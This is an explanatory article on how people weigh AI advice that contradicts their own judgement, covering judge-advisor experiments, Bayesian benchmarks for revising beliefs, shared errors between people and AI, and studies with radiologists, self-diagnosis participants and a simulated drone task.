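# Conflicting AI Advice: Its Effects on Human Judgement and Situational Awareness

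## When an AI system contradicts a person: the decision and its possible outcomes

Conflicting AI advice is a recommendation from an AI system that differs from what a person has already concluded. Doctors can encounter it when software reads the same scan they do, as can people who ask a chatbot about a decision they have partly made. Research on the subject grew out of older work in psychology on how people take advice from one another. Researchers study how people respond to the contradiction and whether it improves their decisions.

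*Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* describes a patient whose pelvic X-ray report did not mention a fracture. Software analysed the same image and marked one in the neck of the femur, where the bone had cracked without the pieces shifting. A CT scan confirmed the fracture. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 radiographers and students with software that was often wrong. On one examination with nothing abnormal in it, the software reported pathology with 65 per cent confidence. A radiographer who sees nothing abnormal in either patient faces the same disagreement with the software both times. The software's stated confidence is little help in resolving it, since on another examination in the study it missed real pathology with 99.3 per cent confidence.

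### Judgement, advice and conflict

The *initial judgement* is what the person concludes before seeing the AI's advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) defines *advice* from human advisers as any opinion or information that one person shares with another about a specific decision. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues) extends the idea to machines, but only where the AI provides input and leaves the decision to the person. This definition excludes systems that act on their own or act unless somebody stops them.

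A *conflict* is a case in which the AI's advice differs from the person's initial judgement, regardless of who is right. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) writes this as h ≠ ŷ, where h is the person's initial decision and ŷ is the AI's recommendation. Another variable, a, equals 1 if the person accepts the recommendation and 0 if not. The *adoption rate* is the share of conflicts in which a = 1.

*Trust* is an attitude towards the system, and *reliance* is acting on its advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, where trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance concerns what people do. Trust and reliance don't always match, because reliance also depends on how sure people are of their own answer. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the neglect of advice to both confidence in one's first decision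 and low trust in the advice. A radiographer can therefore think well of the software and still keep a diagnosis she is certain of.

Some research merges the two. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the distance a person moves towards the advice as a behavioural measure of trust. This measure is usefully continuous, but it gives the same score to a confident expert and a suspicious novice who both ignore the advice, although only the novice distrusts the system.

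Direct evidence of a gap between trusting an AI system and changing one's mind because of it is suggestive at best. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked twelve radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnostic reports to rate their trust in the software from 0 to 5 and to state whether its output would change their minds. Trust was higher where they agreed with the software, but it had practically no correlation with changing their minds (−0.007). But only 2 of the 216 answers were a clear yes and 35 were "maybe", so a strong correlation was hardly possible. In the team's 2025 experiment, trust fell by 0.7 points among both students and qualified radiographers, yet the students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 32.7 per cent of answers, against 19.3 per cent for the radiographers.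 The students' trust was also slightly higher throughout, so attitude may still explain part of the difference.

### The judge-advisor experiment

To count conflicts, a researcher has to know what the person thought before receiving the advice. The standard method, the judge-advisor system, comes from Sniezek and Buckley (1995) in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that research on group decisions mostly dealt with members of equal standing, while research on individual decisions left out interaction. Neither fitted the common arrangement in which one person decides and another only recommends. The judge-advisor system separates these roles. The judge usually forms an opinion independently, then receives the advice, and then gives a final answer for which the judge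 alone is responsible.

Experiments with AI follow the same sequence, with an AI as the adviser. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. When a participant's first prediction differed from the AI's, comparing their first and last answers shows how they resolved the conflict.

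Many studies and most workplaces use a shorter sequence. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes it as a cycle in which a case comes in, the AI suggests an action, the person decides, and the result follows. Nobody records what the person thought before seeing the suggestion, and the person may never form an independent view after seeing it. A final answer that matches the AI's can mean that the person already agreed or that they changed their mind.

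A count of final disagreements does not show how often people adopted the AI's answer. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* reports that radiologists who had the software's reading available while they worked differed from it in 144 of 1,143 cases (12.6 per cent). This result is equally consistent with 144 initial conflicts in which the radiologists never changed their answer, an adoption rate of zero, and with 400 initial conflicts in which they adopted the software's answer 256 times, a rate of 64 per cent.

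A partial remedy is to have people judge every case twice, at separate times. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists read 500 women's mammograms without AI, wait a month, and read them again with it. This works for measuring average accuracy but less well for studying single conflicts, because a radiologist may read the same image differently a month later even without advice, and that change would look the same as a response to the AI.

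The judge-advisor experiment has weaknesses too. Kämmer and colleagues describe a typical laboratory study in which participants get advice from an anonymous source, whether they want it or not, and decide within minutes. Committing to a first answer may also change how people treat later advice. Some versions, such as *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), show participants the AI's advice only when it differs from their first answer. That study did so to save time, because none of ten students in a preliminary test had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. But participants learned the rule, so they could tell that the AI agreed with them when no advice appeared.

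### Four outcomes in 1,000 cases

Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The person alone is right in 700 and the AI in 850. Their errors are assumed to be independent, so the AI is as likely to be right when the person is wrong as when the person is right. Multiplying the proportions gives the share of cases in each of four outcomes.

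| Outcome | Calculation | Cases | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.85 | 595 | Agreement |
| Only the AI right | 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.85 | 255 | Conflict |
| Only the person right | 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.15 | 105 | Conflict |
| Both wrong | 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.15 | 45 | Agreement |

The AI is right in 255 of the 360 conflicts, about 71 per cent. A person who always keeps their own answer finishes with a score of 700, one who always switches to the AI's finishes with 850, and one who resolves every conflict correctly finishes with 955. Under-reliance, keeping one's own wrong answer against right advice, can occur only in the 255 conflicts where the AI is right, and over-reliance, giving up one's own right answer for wrong advice, only in the other 105.

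The remaining 45 errors pass without warning. To the person, they look like the 595 cases in which both are right, and the AI's agreement gives no reason to look again. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for a described patient and then heard an AI recommendation. When it confirmed their choice, they changed the diagnosis in 1.2 per cent of trials, and their confidence rose. If the confirmed answer is wrong, the AI's agreement entrenches the mistake, which is called *false confirmation*. The researchers could not count such cases because they scored no diagnosis as correct. They also offered three diagnoses instead of two, which allows a fifth outcome in which the person and the AI disagree and both are wrong.

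Real figures come reasonably close to the example. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People and AI conflicted in about 33 per cent of cases. Only the AI was right in 21 per cent of all cases, and only the person in 13 per cent (the figures are rounded). The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases overall so, by subtraction, both were right in roughly 56 per cent and both were wrong in roughly 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 per cent. Pooling easy tasks with hard ones could produce some of that difference, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that assuming independence understates how often both are wrong.

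The assumption matters because the table also depends on *error overlap*, the extent to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. If they shared 90 errors instead of 45, the person would still be right in 700 cases and the AI in 850, but conflicts would drop from 360 to 270 and undetected errors would double.

A high conflict rate can result from poor human judgement rather than a poor AI. In Berger and colleagues' data, the rate ranged from 22 per cent for judging the tone of book reviews to 49 per cent for spotting fake hotel reviews. People judging the hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Someone guessing at random on a yes-or-no question will disagree with an adviser half the time on average, however good the adviser is.

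Whether the person or the AI tends to be right in a conflict also varies with the task. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, the patients had brittle bone disease. Most of the radiologists contradicted the software in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. Always deferring to the AI works well in the 1,000-case example but would have done badly in this study.

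These counts cover only people's answers. A person can adopt a correct answer without knowing what in the image supports it, or keep a wrong one despite noticing every relevant detail. Researchers therefore have to measure decision quality separately from *situational awareness*, which is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

### Conflicts over facts, actions and values

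The 1,000-case table presupposes an answer key. Whether one exists depends on what the disagreement is about.

A conflict over facts concerns a question that evidence can settle, at least in principle, such as whether a bone is broken, which a CT scan may show. Goh and colleagues checked their mammogram readings against biopsies and two years of follow-up. Rainey and colleagues (2024) had no established diagnoses, so they used a weaker standard, the majority view of the radiographers. On 3 of 30 examinations, the software marked pathology where the majority saw none, and the study counted these as false positives. Under this standard, the AI counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority. All three examinations had below-average image quality, so a second reader might have found real pathology that the majority missed.

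Psychologists studied this kind of disagreement well before computers gave advice. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) traces the work to Hammond's 1965 theory of "cognitive conflict" between people who perform the same judgement task. Two people can want the same result but interpret the evidence differently.

An AI system's advice can conflict with a person's decision even when their estimates of the facts match. The mammography software in Singapore produced a risk score from 0 to 100 per cent, and the researchers gave the radiologists several cut-offs above which a score would count as positive. Suppose the software and a radiologist both put a woman's chance of cancer at 10 per cent. Calling her back is the better choice if a missed cancer is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.10 × 9 equals 0.90 × 1. A radiologist who thinks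 it is twenty times as bad will call her back, but software with a cut-off of 15 per cent will not flag her. Later tests can show whether she had cancer but not which cut-off was right, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is. People at work also have options that a yes-or-no experiment leaves out. According to the editorial *Artificial intelligence and radiographer preliminary image evaluation*, reporting radiographers expected to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with an AI tool.

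A conflict over values may have no correct answer. Park and colleagues gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Each participant saw three AI advisers. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant ranked lower, and the third argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option. Participants picked the third adviser most often, in 40 per cent of selections, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The preference is modest, and the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, so a participant might have chosen differently if asked directly. Still, the result suggests that people do not treat every contradiction as a fault in the adviser. If a parent turns down the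 promotion after such advice, the decision cannot be classed as over-reliance or under-reliance, because both terms require a right answer. One can still examine the decision's *coherence*, meaning whether it fits the parent's other beliefs and commitments.

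## How far a person should move after contradictory advice

For questions of fact, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, provides a benchmark for how much a contradiction should change a person's mind. The change depends on how sure the person was before the advice and how much more often the AI disagrees with them when they are wrong than when they are right.

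### Bayes' rule in a yes-or-no conflict

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A person who is 70 per cent sure has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. After a conflict:

*new odds = initial odds × (chance of a conflict if the person is right ÷ chance of a conflict if the person is wrong)*

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right when the person and the AI disagree. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time whether or not the person is right, the ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. In the 1,000-case example, the person is right 70 per cent of the time, so a contradiction makes the odds that the person is right fall from 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.176 = 0.41. That gives the person a 29 per cent chance of being right and the AI a 71 per cent chance, which matches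 the count, where the AI was right in 255 of 360 conflicts.

The 70 per cent is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose the person is 95 per cent sure about one X-ray. Their initial odds of being right are 19 to 1, and 19 × 0.176 = 3.35, so they still have a 77 per cent chance of being right after the AI disagrees. They should keep their answer but feel less sure of it. Under these assumptions, a person should keep an answer when their confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy, and otherwise switch.

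Suppose the person is 95 per cent sure in 400 of the 1,000 cases and right in 380 of them. In the other 600 they are little better than guessing and are right 320 times, so they are still right in 700 cases altogether. If they keep their own answers in the 400 and take the AI's in the 600, where it is right 510 times, they finish with 890 right answers, compared with 850 if they always defer.

This calculation works only if the person's confidence is accurate. Someone who is 95 per cent confident but right only 80 per cent of the time has real odds of 4 to 1 of being right, and disagreement from the AI reduces those odds to 0.71 to 1. The AI is then right 59 per cent of the time, but the overconfident person will keep answers they should give up, even if they do the arithmetic correctly.

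A single accuracy figure for the AI can mislead too. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, but it recognised 83 per cent of the people over 21 and only 70 per cent of those under. A recommendation of "under 21" was therefore stronger evidence than one of "over 21". If the AI's errors were independent of the participant's, a participant who was 80 per cent sure that someone was under 21 should have dropped to 59 per cent when the AI disagreed. A participant who was 80 per cent sure that someone was over 21 should have dropped to 49 per cent, which makes "under 21" slightly more likely.

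The initial odds must also include how common the condition is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those who do not. One flag, taken alone, raises the probability of disease to 6.5 per cent, and independent flags from both raise it to 83.1 per cent. If one flags the patient and the other does not, the same arithmetic gives about 2 per cent, whichever of them raised the flag, so the patient is healthy in nearly all of their conflicts even though the two are equally accurate.

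### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, especially when they look at the same image, so their errors overlap. The table compares the original example with one in which both accuracies stay the same but shared errors rise from 45 to 100.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 650 |
| Only the AI right | 255 | 200 |
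| Only the person right | 105 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 100 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 93% | 87% |
| Chance that the AI is right in a conflict | 71% | 80% |

When the person and the AI share more mistakes, their agreement is less reassuring, because mistakes that used to show up as disagreements now look like consensus. The AI is also right in a larger share of the disagreements that remain. Each additional shared error removes one case where only the AI was right and one where only the person was right. With independent errors, the person is right in 105 of the AI's 150 mistakes. The AI is right in 150 more cases than the person overall, so it alone is right in 255. With 55 more shared errors, the person alone is right in 50 cases and the AI alone in 200, so a disagreement is less likely to mean that the person has caught an AI mistake.

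*Correlation neglect* is treating evidence that two sources share as if each had found it independently. A person who knows both accuracies but ignores the overlap will use the left-hand column when the right-hand one applies. They will be too confident when the AI agrees with them and too reluctant to switch when it doesn't.

Even with overlap, the person should sometimes keep their own answer. The likelihood ratio is now (50 ÷ 700) ÷ (200 ÷ 300), or 0.107. If the same ratio applies when the person is 95 per cent sure, they still have a 67 per cent chance of being right after contradictory advice.

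### Numerical estimates and double-counting

When the answer is a number, the person can move part of the way towards the advice. The *weight of advice* is the distance they move divided by the distance between their initial estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

The best weight to give the AI's advice depends on how large each party's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the standard deviation of their errors (a measure of typical size) is 10 for the person and 5 for the AI. If the errors are independent, the best weight is 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8, so the person should move from 40 to 56. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the person should move to 60. In that case, the person's error is the AI's error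 plus unrelated noise, so averaging would only add noise to the AI's estimate.

Amin and colleagues use a similar model to work out when advice does harm. They imagine a pool of equally informative clues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI has. The *overlap coefficient* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The gain from seeing the advice is then:

*gain = value of the AI's information beyond what the person knows − cost of using it badly*

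Seeing the advice can leave someone with correlation neglect worse off, because they count the shared clues twice. This can't happen to a perfect Bayesian, who has no second term and can always ignore the advice.

Suppose a person has ten clues, plus background knowledge worth another ten. The AI has three clues, two of which the person already has. Without advice, the person's expected squared error is 0.500 in the model's units. Using the AI's estimate perfectly would reduce the error to 0.491, but treating the estimate as independent would increase the error to 0.510. The person would then do worse than with no advice, even though one of the AI's clues was new.

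A stronger AI can help even a person who double-counts. If the AI has nine clues and the person has six of them, the overlap is still two-thirds, but the same person's error falls to 0.488. When the overlap coefficient is below one-half, even a weak AI helps such a person. When it is above one-half, the AI helps only if its information exceeds a certain share of everything the person knows, including background knowledge. That share is twice the overlap coefficient minus one, which here is a third, or 6.7 clues.

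The overlap coefficient may not fall as AI systems improve. Amin and colleagues show that if a better AI only draws more clues from the same sources, the proportion of its clues that the person already has stays roughly constant. That proportion would change if the AI gained a new source, such as another kind of scan, or if the person started looking at different things. These results are mathematical, and the researchers leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future work. They also assume that the person knows exactly how reliable the AI is and makes no mistake except double-counting.

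### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for double-counting among professionals. They gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

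For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with the average view of five chest specialists, because many of these findings have no definitive test. They had 33 of the radiologists assess 60 patients in all four experimental conditions, at least two weeks apart, to see how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

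The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, but on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' view. The AI's probabilities did contain useful information, since a statistical combination of them and the radiologists' unaided estimates would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists.

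The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI improved the radiologists' estimates when it gave a probability of disease below 20 per cent, but worsened them when it gave a middling probability. It also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that there was no disease. Additional information should not make a Bayesian with correct beliefs worse off on average, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were combining the evidence incorrectly.

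They then estimated how much weight the radiologists had given to each source, using the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. A Bayesian would give a weight of 1 to their own judgement and 1 to whatever the AI adds to it. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave 0.88 to their own judgement and 0.26 to the AI's evidence, which they treated as independent of their own.

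In the 1,000-case example, a person who is 70 per cent sure and receives contradictory advice should drop to 29 per cent and switch answers. With the radiologists' weights, they would drop only to 57 per cent and keep their answer. A person who is 95 per cent sure should drop to 77 per cent but would drop only to 89 per cent with those weights.

However, underweighting the AI cannot explain the harm. A person who only underweights good evidence moves too little in the right direction, which is still better than not moving. Ignoring the dependence between the two sources can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and an AI gives one patient a 30 per cent probability of having it. On its own, that is a reason to raise one's estimate. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow for which the AI usually gives 60 per cent, the lower figure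 suggests that something else in the image counts against the disease, and she should lower her estimate.

Such situations were common in the experiment. In 22.5 per cent of assessments, the AI's probability pointed one way on its own and the other way once the researchers took the radiologist's unaided judgement into account. In these assessments, seeing the AI increased the average distance from the specialists' view, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.042. In another 25.1 per cent, the direction was the same either way and a radiologist who ignored the dependence would not have moved too far. There, the distance fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4 per cent, where the radiologist risked overshooting, it rose by 0.032, so the changes nearly cancelled out across all assessments.

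When the AI gave a very low probability, the radiologists revised their estimates downwards and improved. This doesn't fit the rival explanation that radiologists revise only upwards because they fear being blamed for missed disease.

The evidence that the AI failed to help on average is stronger than the evidence about why. The main result held under several other ways of constructing the specialists' standard, although the five specialists could be wrong, and they had the clinical history while the AI did not. The explanation depends on a statistical model that the researchers had not registered in advance. To estimate what the AI added, they also had to assume that the radiologists' reported probabilities captured everything that both they and the AI had seen in an image. The weights are also averages, and 48 per cent of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

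### When the AI's accuracy is unknown

So far, the benchmark has assumed that the person knows how accurate the AI is. Kovach and colleagues point out that without this knowledge there is no single Bayesian answer, because how far the person should move depends on what they assume about the AI. In their experiment, telling half the participants the AI's accuracy hardly changed how far they moved.

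A published accuracy figure may also come from cases unlike the one being judged. High accuracy in other patients would have been a poor guide to how well the fracture software worked for the children with brittle bone disease. Radiologists were usually right when they contradicted the software about those children.

A person who can assign probabilities to the AI's possible accuracies can still use Bayes' rule. Suppose they think the AI is equally likely to be 85 per cent or 55 per cent accurate on this kind of case. Its expected accuracy is 70 per cent, so if they are 70 per cent sure of their own answer and the AI disagrees, the two answers are equally likely to be right. If they knew the AI was 85 per cent accurate, they should switch to its answer.

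The conflict is also evidence about the AI's accuracy. For the person who is 70 per cent sure, the chance that the AI is the more accurate kind falls from 50 to 43 per cent. For someone who is 95 per cent sure, it falls to 29 per cent. A person can therefore be rational to trust an AI less because it contradicts a judgement they are confident in. However, an overconfident person may use the same reasoning to dismiss a good AI for correcting them.

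Some people may have no basis for assigning these probabilities. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can still be certain of benefiting from an AI. They look for a method of using the AI that never does worse than ignoring it, at any level of AI quality the person considers possible, and sometimes does better. For numerical estimates, such a method always exists if the AI is at least slightly informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. The person compares the AI's estimate with the one they would have predicted from their own, then moves their own estimate slightly in the direction of the difference.

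With positively correlated errors, a method passes only if:

*shared error < minimum informativeness of the AI × share of noise in the person's estimates*

Shared error and informativeness are both covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities vary together. If the AI's informativeness could be as low as 0.5, the shared error has to be below 0.1 when noise makes up 20 per cent of the variance in the person's estimates, and below 0.25 when it makes up half. An expert whose estimates contain little noise therefore needs a lower shared error to benefit safely from an AI of unknown quality.

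Byun and Wilder found that the errors of human forecasters and GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, were positively correlated in both datasets they examined. The correlation was 0.963 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure probably overstates how similarly the people and the model reasoned, since an event that nobody expects makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlation to 0.498 on the forecasting questions and −0.338 on the experiments. None of the other instructions they tried made the correlation negative on either dataset.

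This test is very cautious because it requires the person to avoid losing even in the worst case they can imagine. A method can fail it and still be a good bet. Someone who has seen the AI be right in most of 50 similar cases can rule out many of the bad cases and go back to the ordinary calculation.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

People who reject an AI's advice often have a reason based on information the AI didn't have. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, that information was the patient's clinical history. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not, but an AI given only the image cannot tell these patients apart. Giving radiologists the history brought their estimates 4.0 per cent closer to the specialists' view on average.

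A person can include such information using Bayes' rule, as long as they count each piece of evidence only once. Suppose the AI gives a 30 per cent probability of pneumonia from an X-ray. The doctor knows that the patient has a persistent cough, which is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in similar patients without it. The AI's odds of pneumonia are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.71, which is a probability of 63 per cent. If the AI's probabilities are accurate and the cough is independent of what the X-ray shows, the doctor is right to diagnose pneumonia against the AI's advice.

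The AI has already used the X-ray to arrive at its 30 per cent, so she should adjust for the cloudy area only to the extent that she has seen something in it that the AI missed. If she thinks the cloudy area makes pneumonia three times as likely, multiplying again would take her to 84 per cent, but it would count twice whatever the AI had already seen there.

A person may not know which evidence the AI has used. Amin and colleagues note that an exact Bayesian answer depends on how often the person and the AI are each right in every combination of circumstances, which people rarely know. People can also easily use private information as an excuse to keep their own answer, since everyone knows something that the AI doesn't. That information supports the person's answer only if it is more likely when the person is right than when the AI is. For example, a cough that is equally common in patients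 with and without pneumonia has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the doctor no reason to overrule the AI.

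## How far people do move, and what happens to their confidence

Researchers compare people's behaviour with the Bayesian benchmark using the adoption rate for choices and the weight of advice for numerical estimates. Someone who estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 46 has moved 6 of the 20 units towards the advice, a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. It can't measure how agreement affects a person, because the calculation divides by zero when the advice matches the initial estimate.

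Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. If ten people start at 40 and receive advice of 60, an average of 0.30 could mean that all ten moved to 46, or that three moved to 60 and seven stayed at 40. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists closed the gap with the AI by 18.3 per cent on average, which could likewise be a small shift by everyone or a large one by a few.

The adoption rate does not measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, such as when a radiologist goes from 95 to 77 per cent sure that a bone is intact.

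### How often people switch

In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment on self-diagnosis, 81 participants each judged eight cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, which came with a reason of two or three sentences. The recommendation contradicted each participant in four of the eight cases, for a total of 324 conflicts in 648 trials. Participants switched to the AI's diagnosis in 148 of those conflicts (45.7 per cent), but changed their answer in only 1.2 per cent of trials when the recommendation matched their own diagnosis. Contradiction also slowed their final choice, from an average of 2.7 seconds to 6.0.

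This rate may not hold for real patients. Most participants came from the researchers' own extended networks, and 85 per cent were under 35. The researchers wrote the cases and recommendations themselves, without medical training, and scripted the AI to disagree half the time regardless of what the participant had chosen. They did not designate any diagnosis as correct, so we can't tell how many of the 148 switches were mistakes. Participants were also judging other people's symptoms, and might judge their own differently.

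Adoption was higher still in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), where participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants confirmed or changed their identification and chose whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in a first experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3 per cent in a second with 423. After disagreement, accuracy in the first experiment fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, close to chance.

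UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), describes this as about two-thirds of people letting a robot change their minds. But the percentages are of decisions, not people. Each person faced about six disagreements in twelve rounds and could change their mind in some and not in others.

The participants got no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but in the second experiment they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who thinks the robot is better at the task, and is unsure what they saw, has good reason to switch. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, but twelve rounds provide little evidence of that. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time, working with an independent adviser who is right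 85 per cent of the time, should expect about four disagreements in twelve rounds and will get six or more about one time in five.

The participants therefore erred mainly in assuming the robot was competent. People who rated it as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. They gave these ratings after the simulation, though, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it.

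### Confidence after agreement and after contradiction

In both experiments, confidence rose much more when the AI agreed with participants than it fell when the AI contradicted them. In the self-diagnosis study, average confidence rose by 0.96 points when the AI agreed, from 4.46 to 5.42, and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. The average fall was small because participants who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident in it, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

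The drone experiments, which measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, found a similar pattern. Participants who kept their identification became 16 points more confident when the AI agreed with them and 8 to 9 points less confident when it disagreed. Those who switched were about as sure of their second answer as of their first. Participants who kept their answer despite disagreement had started out more confident than those who switched, with 66 points against 49 in the first experiment.

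Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. They cite an earlier experiment in which people took account of how strongly a human partner agreed with them, but not of how strongly a partner disagreed.

However, some asymmetry would appear even without bias. In the 1,000-case example, a person who is 70 per cent sure and follows Bayes' rule exactly should become 93 per cent sure when the AI agrees. When it disagrees, they should switch to the AI's answer and be 71 per cent sure of it. Their confidence in their final answer therefore rises by 23 points after agreement and by 1 point after contradiction. The comparison between 0.96 and 0.09 also mixes people who switched with people who didn't, so it cannot establish confirmation bias by itself.

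The people who kept their answer are a better test. On a yes-or-no question, a contradiction should lower confidence by more than agreement raises it. For example, if someone is 70 per cent sure and the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, their confidence should rise to 78 per cent if the AI agrees and fall to 61 per cent if it disagrees. With three possible diagnoses, an AI is less likely to agree with a wrong answer by chance, so its agreement is stronger evidence. The same person's confidence should then rise to 88 per cent or fall to 54 per cent, if the other two diagnoses start out equally likely. The fall should still be nearly as large as the rise, but among participants who kept their diagnosis it was little more than a third as large.

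This makes bias more plausible, but a rating from 1 to 7 is not a probability, and the people who kept their answers after a contradiction were not a random sample of participants. In the drone experiments, people with a lower opinion of the robot were more likely to keep their answers when it disagreed with them. If they believed its advice was weak evidence, they were right to lose only a little confidence.

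### The largest changes in belief

The photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues measured belief as a probability, which allows a direct comparison with Bayes' rule. Participants gave their estimates on a slider, which they could adjust after the AI said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a reason or probability. Each of the 377 participants judged 160 photographs, which produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs.

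Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted an extreme belief. Among those who had put the probability at 10 per cent or less, the average rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent after an "over 21" recommendation. Among those who had put it at 90 per cent or more, the average fell from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent when the AI contradicted them. Participants who started near 50 per cent moved by only about 8 points when contradicted. When the AI agreed with an extreme belief, the average change was less than 1 point.

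Bayes' rule predicts the reverse, that a person who is nearly certain should change less than a person who is unsure. Evidence that favours a claim by 4 to 1 moves a belief of 50 per cent to 80 per cent. The same evidence moves a belief of 5 per cent only to 17 per cent, because multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives 4 to 19.

The participants' changes imply that they gave the same recommendation very different weights. Moving from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent multiplies the odds by about 18, whereas moving from 45 to 53 per cent multiplies them by only 1.4. Based on the AI's actual record, an "over 21" recommendation should have multiplied the odds by 2.75, if the AI's errors were independent of the participant's. On that assumption, participants reacted too strongly when they had been nearly certain and too weakly when they had been unsure.

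Kovach and colleagues compared several models of how this could happen. In the *quasi-Bayesian* model, people apply Bayes' rule but give their own belief or the advice too much or too little weight, and may lean towards one answer. Because they still multiply odds, their belief hardly changes when they are nearly certain.

The *contraction rule* assumes that a recommendation brings a particular belief to mind and that people always move the same fraction of the way towards it, which amounts to a constant weight of advice. For "over 21", the best-fitting belief was 85 per cent and the fraction was 0.30. The rule predicts that people who start further away move further. It also predicts that someone who is already 95 per cent sure that a person is over 21 becomes less sure when the AI agrees, which makes little sense.

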